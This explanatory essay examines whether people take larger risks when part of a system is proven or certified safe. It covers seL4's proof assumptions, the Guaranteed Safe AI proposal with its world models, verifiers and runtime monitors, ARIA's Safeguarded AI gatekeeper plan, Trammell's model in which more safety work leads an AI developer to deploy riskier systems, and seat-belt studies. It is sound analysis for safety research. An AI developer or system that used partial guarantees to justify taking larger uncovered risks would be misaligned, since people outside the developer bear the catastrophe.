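# Do people take larger risks when part of a system is proven safe?

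## Safety guarantees, their limits and how people respond to them

A safety guarantee is a proof or an official approval that a component has a stated property under stated assumptions. Engineers can prove, for example, that a program never writes outside its own memory, and a regulator can approve an infusion pump for a given range of drugs and doses. Either kind of guarantee rules out some hazards and leaves others in the same system unchanged, so a proof about the pump's software does not prevent a nurse from hanging the wrong bag.

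Knowing about a guarantee may change how people act. Risk compensation (or the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who studied car safety rules in the 1970s) means taking more risk because a safety measure has made it seem less dangerous. Risk homeostasis is a stronger and much more disputed claim, that people adjust their behavior until they return to a fixed target level of risk. If a guarantee makes people less careful about the hazards it doesn't cover, they lose some of the safety it added, and could in principle lose all of it.

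### What a proof or a certificate establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a written specification, which states exactly what the system must or must not do. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, define a proof as a machine-checked, logically sound argument that establishes one or more properties of a formal model of a system. Such a proof is a deduction from axioms, so it does not by itself establish the empirical claim that a particular physical computer is secure. The paper illustrates this with row-hammer, an attack that changes data in one part of a memory chip by repeatedly accessing the cells next to it. Most proofs about software assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. An attacker can therefore use row-hammer to compromise a verified system without disproving any theorem about it.

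The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers have proved that, on certain processors, the kernel's binary code does what its abstract specification describes and nothing more, and that data cannot change or leak without permission. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* they list what they take for granted:

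- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, as are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write to memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or behave themselves.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model contains every channel through which they could. The developers know this to be false, since an attacker can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes, and they say so.

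The kernel's developers regard the list as a strength, with some reason. Someone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few specific items instead of reading thousands of lines of code. Gerwin Klein, one of them, told a general audience in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and leaves analysts to examine the rest.

The part of a system that a proof does not cover can contain a real security hole. In November 2012 the seL4 team finished a proof, which had taken 3.5 person-years, that the kernel stops unwanted flows of information between programs. They warned in their paper that the proof would not catch a leak through processor state that the kernel never reads. Murray and van Oorschot recount that within a month of the team writing this, a colleague, Anna Lyons, found such a leak on the processor type for which they had verified the kernel. The theorem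 was still sound, but a reader who knew only that seL4 was "proved secure" would have been wrong to rule out such a leak.

A system can also be proven to meet a specification that is itself wrong. The seL4 developers caution that proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The LessWrong post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* likewise says a proof can assure us that the implementation matches the specification, but not that the specification matches the world. Writing a specification that captures what you mean is hard even for small programs. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) tested language models on 189 specification-writing tasks and found that a clarifying dialogue with a simulated developer improved their results in some configurations but not in others.

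A property of one part of a system does not automatically hold for the whole. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, rejects several inferences that users of seL4 might draw. One is that anyone who downloads the kernel has a verified kernel, but the proofs hold only for certain configurations. Others are that a system built on a verified kernel is itself verified, and that "verified" means zero bugs.

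In official certification, an authority, or a laboratory it recognises, decides whether a product meets a written standard for a stated use, mostly on the basis of tests, documents and expert judgement. Some standards also require formal methods. Murray and van Oorschot note that EAL7, the top level of the Common Criteria scheme for evaluating computer products, requires formally verified design and testing. The approval holds only under stated conditions, as a proof holds only under its assumptions. Aviation and car engineers call the conditions for which a system was designed and approved its operating domain. A certificate can also be commercially useful even if nobody understands it. Some government departments are allowed to buy only validated products, and a buyer who chose the verified option has some protection from blame if things go wrong.

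### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues proposed building AI systems around guarantees of this kind. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss failures that users or attackers later find. It defines a guaranteed safe system as having three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

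In their self-driving example, the specification is a "rulebook", a set of ranked rules about collisions, traffic law and so on. The world model is a set of driving scenarios with formal descriptions of the car, the road, the weather and the other road users. The verifier checks that the car follows the rules in those scenarios. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they do not, a simpler backup system takes over with a smaller set of core rules.

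The paper states that its guarantee is relative to the model, and it gives a formula for how much a wrong model weakens the guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the real system meets its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

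The world model used in a safety proof is least likely to describe human behavior in detail. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and readable by human auditors, and they say a model that good would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They therefore suggest strong models for the engineering and weaker ones for the social surroundings. For people they propose nondeterminism, in which the modeller specifies a set of things a person might do, without saying how likely each is, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of them. This is a reasonable approach, but the set is hard to choose. If it includes drivers who swerve in at any distance, hardly any car could pass. If the modeller limits it to what drivers do today, drivers may later behave in ways it doesn't cover.

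The authors illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. They write that its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles in the same operating domain. The evidence for this is modest, since a car that fails once per million miles on average would complete such a run about 37% of the time. They add that the assessment might no longer hold if human drivers get used to these cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that people also change their movements in response to a robot's, so a planner has to predict behavior that shifts as the robot moves. It adds that limits on profiling people make it hard to collect large datasets of such encounters.

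Under the proposal's definition, the world model should include all future effects that bear on the specification, so a guarantee that leaves out changes in how people drive falls short of that definition. Other drivers are easier to include because they are on the road that the modeller describes. A manager who cancels a safety review after reading the certificate is harder to include, because he is reacting to the certificate itself. The modeller would have to predict what people will do when they learn the result of the verification.

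The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the proposal through Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up and that has since changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that general AI models had improved so fast that paying a team to train specialised ones no longer made sense. His successor, Ammann, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that £18 million has moved to tools for writing and checking proofs, and that the programme will begin with cybersecurity. The original aim was an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verified check on its outputs, but she now thinks a timely consensus is less likely. She also expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the surrounding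 assumptions, including those about people, which people will still have to audit.

### Four responses to a guarantee

People can respond to a guarantee in at least four ways that raise the risk from hazards it does not cover.

People may take more risk. For example, a hiker who buys a satellite beacon might choose a harder route or set out in worse weather. The beacon summons rescuers but does not prevent falls. The hiker may understand this and still think the view is worth the risk. This is risk compensation in the strict sense, a choice to trade some of the added safety for something else the person wants. Economists have models of when this trade is worthwhile.

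People may pay less attention when a device protects against a danger. Parents whose baby monitor sounds an alarm when breathing stops look into the cot less often. They do so because the alarm is usually right, not because they have decided to accept more danger. Researchers call this lapse in attention automation complacency when the device is an automated system that somebody is supposed to supervise.

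People may drop other safeguards when part of a system is guaranteed to be safe. For example, a household that fits sprinklers might stop replacing the batteries in its smoke alarms. But sprinklers react to heat, and a smouldering sofa can fill a bedroom with smoke long before it sets one off. In companies, dropping a safeguard tends to be a single decision about a budget or procedure, made by someone the hazard will never affect. It can also be the right decision. On Klein's account, the point of the seL4 proof is that analysts no longer need to spend time on the code it covers. Dropping a check does harm when it also caught problems the guarantee does not cover, and the people who drop it may not know what it caught.

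People may also misread what a guarantee covers. A swimmer might take a phone into the sea because it is rated water-resistant, even though the maker tested it only in fresh water. Murray and van Oorschot write that many non-experts take "proved secure" to mean safe against all possible attacks. They compare a customer who discovers the fine print of an insurance policy after a flood to someone who learns of a proof's assumptions too late.

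One way to tell these apart is to ask what the person would do after learning exactly what the guarantee covers. The swimmer would leave the phone on the beach. The hiker would go anyway. The parents would probably watch more closely for a week or so, and the household would change its batteries unless everyone forgot. Real cases are often mixed. Parents who check the cot less because they think the alarm also detects overheating have both misunderstood the device and become less attentive. The difference still matters for the remedy, because a clearer label does little to change a choice that people made knowing what the guarantee covers.

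Risk can also rise even if nobody responds to the guarantee. Developers sometimes alter a system to make a proof possible, and Murray and van Oorschot point out that such changes can introduce weaknesses that the proof does not detect. The seL4 team noted that a scheduler they had added to prove the absence of one kind of leak might open another, through timing. An accident caused by such a change would be a harm from seeking the guarantee, but it would not be evidence that the guarantee led people to take larger risks.

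### When the response cancels the gain

A safety guarantee does net harm if riskier behavior causes more accidents than the guarantee prevents. Suppose that a device causes 10 accidents per million uses, 2 from the hazard that the guarantee covers and 8 from other hazards. A perfect guarantee prevents the 2, leaving 8 if nobody changes their behavior. If people then behave in ways that raise the uncovered risk by 10%, there are 8.8 accidents, which cancels 40% of the gain. If the uncovered risk rises by 25%, there are 10 accidents, as many as before, and any larger increase is a net loss.

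In general, write *c* for the covered risk, *u* for the uncovered risk and *k* for the factor by which behavior multiplies the uncovered risk. Accidents go from *c* + *u* to *ku*, so the guarantee does harm when *ku* > *c* + *u*, that is, when

*k* > 1 + *c*/*u*.

Everything turns on the ratio of covered to uncovered risk:

| Covered risk (accidents per million uses) | Uncovered risk (accidents per million uses) | Rise in uncovered risk that cancels a perfect guarantee |
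|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | about 5% |
| 2 | 8 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 900% |

A small lapse in care can therefore cancel the benefit of a guarantee against a minor hazard, but it would take a very large one to do so when the guarantee covers the main hazard. The break-even rise is also smaller if the guarantee is imperfect. If it stops 90% of the covered accidents in the example and carelessness has no effect on the other 10%, 0.2 accidents remain and the break-even rise falls from 25% to 22.5%.

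The formula applies to all four responses, since each acts through *k*. It assumes that people use the device as often as before. If they use it more because it is safer, the number of accidents can rise even as the risk per use falls. In the example, 25% more use is again enough to bring the total back to where it started, although the extra use presumably has some value to the people who chose it. The value of *k* can also fall below 1. If a proof spares analysts from checking 7,500 lines of code, and they spend the time on the assembly and start-up routines and reduce the uncovered risk by a tenth, the example ends at 7.2 accidents instead of 8.

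## Models of why people take back a safety gain, and when they do

The break-even formula shows how much riskier behavior must become to cancel the benefit of a guarantee, but it does not predict how people will behave. Economists and psychologists have built several models that do, and the models disagree about whether people take back some, all or more than all of a safety gain.

### Safety as a cut in the price of risk

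In 1938 the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks wrote that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because a driver soon learns the shorter stopping distance and keeps the same relative safety margin. Winston (2016) traces the modern version of this idea, the "offset hypothesis", to a 1970 paper by Lave and Weber and credits Peltzman with applying it rigorously. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman argued that the American car safety rules of the 1960s had made accidents less harmful and that drivers had responded by taking more risk.

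Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes a model of why drivers take back part of a safety gain. Drivers want what Peltzman called driving intensity, meaning speed, thrills and whatever else makes a trip quicker or more fun but also more dangerous. To get more intensity, they accept a higher probability of death. A padded dashboard makes a crash less deadly, so each unit of intensity now adds less risk. A driver who changed nothing would get the whole benefit. But just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls, he drives more intensely when intensity adds less risk, and so loses some of the benefit.

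How much of the safety gain he gives back depends on how strongly he responds to the lower risk. Let *p* be the risk that each unit of intensity carries, which acts as its price, and *I* the amount of intensity, so his total risk is *p* × *I*. Suppose a device halves *p*. If he raises *I* by 30%, his total risk falls to 65% of what it was, and he keeps 70% of the gain. If he doubles *I*, his total risk returns to its original level, and if he more than doubles it, the device has made him less safe. The economist David Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, makes the same point in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Under the law of demand, people buy more when a price falls, but they don't necessarily spend more in total. Henderson adds that faster driving is itself a benefit, which a count of deaths leaves out.

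The device lowers *p* only for people inside the car. A rise in *I* also endangers pedestrians, so the driver can become safer while the street becomes more dangerous for people outside the car. In the first section's terms, the occupants' injuries are the covered risk and the pedestrians' are the uncovered one. Peltzman believed his data showed such a shift. Decades later, in Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the 1975 estimate "a primitive piece of work" and said his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the response.

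Leonard Evans disputes the theory in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), doubting that drivers weigh minutes against danger at all. He describes people who leave work, wait for a lift that is slower than the stairs and walk slowly to their cars, and he finds it implausible that they start trading seconds for a risk of death once they get in. He also can't picture a drunk driver speeding to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. These are good reasons not to take the model as a description of what drivers think. They weaken its main prediction less, because Evans himself expects drivers to use up part of any improvement in brakes or tires that they can feel.

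Economists often defend the prediction with a thought experiment, usually credited to Gordon Tullock, about a steering wheel with a spike that points at the driver's chest. Evans's version is a car full of dynamite that explodes at the smallest impact. Nobody would drive either car carelessly. Evans thinks this is because the dynamite makes death a real possibility rather than a distant abstraction. The examples show that people respond to a huge change in danger, but they are weak evidence about how people respond when an already tiny risk gets a little smaller.

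Evans prefers to measure the response without assuming a cause. He writes

actual safety change = (1 + *f*) × expected safety change,

where the expected change is what engineers predict if nobody alters their behavior, and *f* measures the feedback from users. If *f* is 0, the engineers are right. Between 0 and −1, people take back part of the gain. At −1 they take back all of it, and below −1 the measure does harm. A positive *f* means that people become more careful as well. In the first section's example, a perfect guarantee removed 2 accidents out of 10 and carelessness added 0.8, which makes *f* equal to −0.4. In a test that Evans ran with a colleague, drivers pulled out in front of an oncoming car, and a more powerful engine gave them half a second of extra margin. They accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, for an *f* of about −0.74.

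### Risk homeostasis

Risk homeostasis amounts to the claim that *f* always returns to −1 unless something changes how much risk people want. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the population's target level of risk. On this account, people continually compare the risk they feel exposed to with the amount they are willing to accept. They speed up or pay less attention when a road feels safer than that, and slow down when it feels more dangerous, until the two levels match.

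The target level of risk can change because it depends on the benefits and disadvantages that people see in safe and unsafe behavior (ILO Encyclopaedia, 2011). Wilde therefore recommended changing these, for example by rewarding drivers who have not crashed and penalizing those who have. In his theory, better roads and cars bring only temporary gains. If he were right, a guarantee on one component could never lower the long-run accident rate, however much of the danger it covered.

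People may also compensate in a different activity. *Risk homeostasis theory*, by Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, lists three ways the theory says people can cancel a change in risk: behaving differently in the same environment, switching to another mode (from a car to a motorcycle, say), or changing whether they expose themselves to the danger at all. The paper adds that this account has little empirical support so far. The account also makes the theory hard to test, because a study that finds no change in driving could have missed a change elsewhere.

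Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries per head immediately fell sharply, and Vrolix reports that accident rates returned to their previous levels over about a year. This is good evidence that drivers take more care when they perceive more danger. But the same pattern would occur if drivers had no target level of risk. The new rule actually became less dangerous as they learned it, so they had less reason to be cautious.

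The main objections to the theory are these:

- It can explain any result. Masliah (2018), in *A Primer on Risk Compensation*, relays the complaint of the traffic researcher Rune Elvik. If accidents stay constant, the target did not change, and if they fall, the target must have changed. Wilde gave no way to measure the target separately, which would be the obvious way out.
- Risk varies too much. Evans cites death rates per mile that are over 800% higher on some rural American roads than on urban Interstates, and over 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988. Wilde's target concerns risk per hour, but Evans argues that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours could bring such gaps near zero.
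- People would have to estimate risks that they cannot perceive. Masliah notes that some of the probabilities are extremely small and that people are bad at judging those.

A weaker version of homeostasis avoids the second objection. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) describes homeostasis as a proposed psychological mechanism that keeps *perceived* risk constant, with no necessary link to the objective chance of harm. Drivers could in principle feel exactly as safe as their great-grandparents did while dying far less often, if they underestimate how much safer cars have become. Evans grants that this is possible. This version is much less alarming because it allows accident rates to fall permanently.

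### How a safety improvement can lower the chance of survival

Peltzman left the size of the response open. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a model in which a fully rational decision-maker takes back more than the whole gain. His example is an AI developer that decides how powerful a system to deploy, but the algebra fits anyone who chooses how far to push a dangerous activity. It uses three quantities:

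- *S* is the amount of safety work that people outside the developer have already done.
- *C* stands for capabilities: how powerful the system is, or how widely the developer deploys it. Trammell scales *C* so that each extra unit is worth one extra unit of value to the developer.
- *k* is how much better the developer considers life without the system than a catastrophe. (It has nothing to do with the *k* in the break-even formula.)

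The system either causes a catastrophe, which the developer values at 0, or works, which it values at *C* + *k*. The probability that it works is exp(−*C*/*S*). This equals 1 when the developer deploys nothing and falls as *C* rises, but it falls more slowly when *S* is large. The developer's expected payoff is therefore

exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

To find the best *C*, take the derivative with respect to *C* and set it to zero:

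exp(−*C*/*S*) × [1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*] = 0.

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be, which gives

*C* = *S* − *k*.

If *S* is smaller than *k*, the developer deploys nothing and survival is certain. Otherwise, putting the best *C* back into exp(−*C*/*S*) gives the probability of survival:

exp(−(*S* − *k*)/*S*) = exp(*k*/*S* − 1).

Safety work now matters only through *k*/*S*, which shrinks as *S* grows. So for any positive *k*, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. With *k* = 1 the numbers are:

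| Safety work *S* | Capabilities the developer chooses | Probability of survival | Survival if *C* had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

If *k* = 0, meaning the developer considers life without the system as bad as the catastrophe, the probability of survival stays at exp(−1), or about 0.37, however much safety work anyone does. It rises with *S* only if *k* is negative, meaning the developer considers life without the system worse than the catastrophe.

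One more small unit of *C* raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer does best when the two are equal, so when *S* doubles, *C* + *k* has to double too. With *k* = 1, going from *S* = 2 to *S* = 4 takes *C* + 1 from 2 to 4, so *C* triples from 1 to 3. The developer is better off by its own standards, because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 even as the chance of catastrophe goes from 39% to 53%. People outside the developer, who share the catastrophe and perhaps little of the payoff, may not want this trade.

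The model also describes a guarantee that covers only part of a system. If 1/*S* is the danger per unit of *C*, and a perfect proof eliminates half of that danger, the effect is the same as doubling *S* from 2 to 4. The developer triples *C*, so its exposure to the other half of the danger triples, a rise of 200%. As the first section showed, a rise of 100% is enough to cancel a perfect guarantee when covered and uncovered risks are equal.

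### What the model's result depends on

The result depends on benefits growing without limit. Suppose instead that raising *C* above 3 brings no benefit. With *k* = 1, the developer reaches that ceiling when *S* is 4 and then stops raising *C*, so further safety work increases survival from 0.47 back to 0.61 at *S* = 6 and 0.69 at *S* = 8. Survival therefore first falls and then rises as safety work increases. Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. When planes were as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody died in air crashes because almost nobody flew. As planes became safer, more people flew and there were more crashes. Once airlines were flying about as they would if safety were no concern, further safety improvements saved lives.

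So people must currently be holding back because of danger. Trammell guesses that if heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than it does today. Racing is another candidate, because a driver who goes slightly faster is noticeably more likely to win. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which fits the case of *k* = 0 rather than the worse one. Traffic researchers arrived at a similar condition from observation. Vrolix reports that Elvik expects drivers to respond more to a measure when they had already adapted to the hazard it removes. For example, drivers who slow down for a narrow road will speed up when someone widens it.

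One reader of Trammell's post objected that AI developers did not show this kind of restraint. If they were already going nearly as fast as they could, safety work could not speed them up much, and it was "purely good in the straightforward way". Trammell largely agreed about the situation in 2024. He replied that restraint might well appear later, if developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits and also posed large risks, and that they would then begin to respond strongly to safety work. The reader also argued that much safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer presses ahead. Trammell accepted that this kind of work differs from just raising *S*.

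The model's result also depends on the developer seeing the safety work before choosing *C*. If it had to choose *C* first, later safety work would raise survival. Real developers respond after a delay, so even an improvement that eventually backfires may reduce risk for some time. The delay also makes the response hard to measure, since a study that ends too soon will miss it. The model has only one developer and leaves competition between developers to other work.

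The exact shape of the survival curve matters less. Trammell shows that if survival is 1 − *C*²/*S* and *k* is 0, the developer settles at a survival probability of two thirds, again regardless of *S*. The result depends on safety work reducing the risk added by a given increase in *C*. Safety work that helps mainly at low levels of *C* avoids this. Trammell therefore recommends safety work on the moderately capable systems that developers would have released anyway, rather than on those they have held back out of fear.

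The result doesn't depend on developers making a mistake, but a mistake lowers their chance of survival. A developer that believes others have done twice as much safety work as they really have chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, it sets *C* to 3 and survives with a probability of 0.22 instead of 0.61. An older model by the psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg, which Vrolix describes, relies entirely on this kind of error. In it, safety falls when people's sense of safety grows faster than safety itself, as it does when they overestimate what a guarantee covers.

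### Effort that follows rewards

People can also undo a safety gain without wanting more risk, by shifting their effort elsewhere. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. This is a case of what economists call moral hazard, in which one side of a bargain cannot observe how careful the other side is. The full model includes noisy measurements and workers who dislike uncertain pay, but a simpler version is enough here.

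A worker splits effort between a covered task, such as the work needed to get a component certified, and an uncovered one, such as checking everything around it. Call the two efforts *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the rewards for each unit of them *a*₁ and *a*₂. Rewards can include pay, promotion or professional pride. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise

*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − ½(*t*₁² + *t*₂² + 2γ*t*₁*t*₂).

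The last part is the cost of effort. If γ is positive, work on one task makes work on the other more tiring or leaves less time for it. Setting both derivatives to zero gives *a*₁ = *t*₁ + γ*t*₂ and *a*₂ = *t*₂ + γ*t*₁, and solving the pair gives

*t*₂ = (*a*₂ − γ*a*₁)/(1 − γ²),

with the mirror image for *t*₁. Raising the reward for the covered task therefore lowers effort on the uncovered one, although nobody has changed what the uncovered task pays. With γ = 0.5:

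| Situation | Covered effort *t*₁ | Uncovered effort *t*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks rewarded equally (*a*₁ = *a*₂ = 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Bonus for the covered task (*a*₁ = 1.5) | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Larger bonus (*a*₁ = 2) | 2 | 0 |
| A proof does the covered task | 0 | 1 |
| A proof does the covered task, and *a*₂ falls to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the fourth row, the hopeful case, a proof makes the covered work unnecessary, so the worker has more capacity for the rest and *t*₂ rises by half. Klein's argument for the seL4 proof relies on this effect. The theory therefore predicts neglect when rewards follow the certificate, and a proof alone does not cause it. Rewards can also go wrong when managers think the proof covers the whole system, as in the last row. They may then stop valuing the other checks, and effort on those checks falls below its starting level.

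In the fourth row, total effort drops from 1.33 to 1. An employer who notices this may cut the team, but the model does not include that decision. The uncovered task would still be better off than before after a modest cut, but it might not be if the budget shrank in proportion to the code covered.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cannot measure one important task may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward the task it can measure. Researchers have looked in workplaces such as nursing homes for workers shifting effort toward the rewarded task.

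If γ is negative, the two tasks help each other, and rewarding one increases effort on both. Safe habits sometimes spread in this way. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers whose goal was to stop completely at 80% or more of intersections. Drivers at one store helped set the goal, while managers at another imposed it. Both groups met it, but the drivers who had helped set it also used their turn signals and seat belts more. Garza and colleagues attribute this spillover to a sense of personal choice, which the simple model leaves out because it includes only how much each task is rewarded. Other differences between the two stores could also explain the result. They also cite a study in which people who wore masks outdoors without a mandate kept a greater distance from others. That evidence is weaker, because people who choose to wear a mask are probably more careful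 already.

### Hedlund's four conditions

James Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention that he published in 2000, turned the debate into a short checklist. As Vrolix summarises it, people are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure if any one of four conditions is missing:

1. *Visibility.* They notice the measure.
2. *Effect.* It changes something for them, such as how hard the task is, their attitude or how safe they feel.
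3. *Motivation.* They have something to gain by behaving differently.
4. *Control.* They are free to do so. Traffic police enforce few rules rigorously, so drivers have a lot of latitude.

Evans strongly supports the first condition. He knows of no safety change invisible to road users that produced a measurable response, and gives the example of steel beams inside car doors, which most drivers never learn about. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment that is evidence against this condition. Some volunteers wore an eye tracker mounted on a bicycle helmet, and others wore the same device on a baseball cap. The helmet group scored higher on tests of risk-taking, although the researchers had presented the helmet only as a mount and it could not protect anyone from the risks in the tests. The proposed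 explanation is that the helmet primed thoughts of safety. Many other priming results in psychology have failed to replicate, so a single experiment is a weak reason to drop the visibility condition.

The second condition helps explain why some visible measures draw little response. Elvik expects more adaptation to measures that prevent accidents, such as antilock brakes, than to those that make accidents less harmful, such as airbags. A driver feels the effect of better brakes every day but that of an airbag perhaps once in a lifetime. In *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, Bjoernskau links the last two conditions, arguing that a motive is necessary but not sufficient because drivers also need some way to act on it.

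Applied to the kinds of guarantee in the cases that follow, the checklist gives these predictions:

| Guarantee | Which conditions hold | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belt | Visible, but it doesn't change how the car drives | Weak |
| Antilock brakes | All four, for drivers who brake hard enough to feel them | Moderate to strong |
| Driver assistance | All four; it frees the driver's attention | Strong |
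| Flight envelope protection | Visible to trained pilots, but airlines control how they fly | Rare, and likelier where rules are loose |
| Drug limits in an infusion pump | Visible to nurses, who are short of time but work under hospital rules | Depends on how closely the hospital supervises |
| Verified software | Invisible to most users, visible to the engineers and managers who chose it | None from users, possible from engineers and managers |

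The last row shows a weakness in the checklist. Hedlund wrote about road users, who respond to a measure that someone else imposed. In an airline, a hospital or a software company, the people who control the operators can also respond to the guarantee. Tight rules will stop a nurse from skipping a manual check because the pump seems reliable, but the hospital can still delete that check from the rules.

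## Seat belts, antilock brakes and roofers' harnesses

Seat belts, antilock brakes and roofers' harnesses protect people but leave them to choose how much risk to take. A belted driver still chooses his speed, and a roofer in a harness still chooses how near the edge to stand. Since Peltzman's 1975 study of American car regulation, researchers have argued about how much of this protection people offset by taking larger risks.

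### Peltzman's result and the re-analyses

According to Econlib, in the mid to late 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, windshields that resist penetration, steering columns that absorb energy and dual braking systems. Most of this equipment helps only the people inside the car, and only once a crash has begun. Peltzman compared published death figures with economic and other variables that might explain them, and found no drop that regulation could account for. His most confident result was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars had cancelled the gain to occupants. In his monograph of the same year, Peltzman was more cautious about behavior and called the evidence broadly consistent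 with some increase in risk-taking.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, examined the conflict between Peltzman's results and studies of crashes, which had found that belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants. He re-analysed Peltzman's data and found numerous errors. Peltzman's model also failed to predict death rates for the years before regulation, a serious fault because the method depends on predicting how many people would have died without the rules. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, kept the basic model but fitted it to richer data. He found that the rules had done a lot to reduce deaths, with "little or no evidence" that drivers had offset them.

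Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, instead used data on 236,000 individual vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After adjusting for the vehicles' type and age, he estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more. The owners of regulated cars may have driven differently for other reasons, but that difference would have to be large to turn a rise in pedestrian deaths into a fall.

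By 1984 the idea of a full offset had spread well beyond Peltzman. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, wrote that many researchers believed safety standards had failed to save lives and inferred that safer cars induce more dangerous driving. In 1949 the traffic researcher Smeed had already warned against assuming an exact offset, in a passage quoted in *Science Serving Society*. He expected drivers to go faster on better roads but saw no reason why the number of accidents should always end up the same.

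### Seat-belt laws

Safety equipment can also fail to lower the death rate because people don't use it. US law required seat belts in new cars from 1968, but in 1985 only 19% of Americans wore them, according to Maheshri and Winston's *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026). New York was the first state to require people to wear them. By 1995, 49 states had some kind of belt law and use had reached about 68%.

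Because states passed seat belt laws at different times, economists can compare deaths in states that had just passed a law with deaths in states that had not. Cohen and Einav (2003) did this and found that the laws clearly reduced deaths. They found no evidence that higher belt use changed how people drove. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2024) added 22 years of data, used a newer statistical method, and got estimates of the effect on deaths consistent with the earlier ones.

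Researchers in Canada compared driving in Newfoundland and Nova Scotia before and after Newfoundland began to enforce a seat belt law. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland but barely changed in Nova Scotia, which had no law. Observers recorded speeds, following distances, how often drivers stopped at amber lights, and how they turned left across oncoming traffic. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways after the law. Some people do respond to wearing a belt, as in a 1994 experiment where drivers went faster and took less care with one on. But if that response were common and lasting, it should have shown up in Newfoundland.

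Maheshri and Winston still think that standard research exaggerates how much belts reduce deaths. A driver's chance of dying is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance of dying in it. Crash tests and police reports measure only the second of these, so they miss any extra crashes that belted drivers cause. Studies based on them estimate that belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of state laws put the reduction at around 10%. Maheshri and Winston see the gap as a sign of how large the error is when researchers study only crashes and ignore behavioral offsets.

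Compensation is unlikely to explain most of that gap. Suppose a belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 45%, the figure from one set of crash tests, and the true overall reduction is only 10%. If extra risk-taking explained the whole difference, belted drivers would have to get into serious crashes 64% more often, since 0.55 × 1.64 is about 0.90. Neither Cohen and Einav nor the Canadian observers found an effect anywhere near that large. Maheshri and Winston themselves note that cautious people are more likely to wear belts, so belted drivers look safer in the crash data partly because they are more cautious. The more careful of the unbelted drivers may also be the first to obey a belt law, while those most likely to crash stay unbelted.

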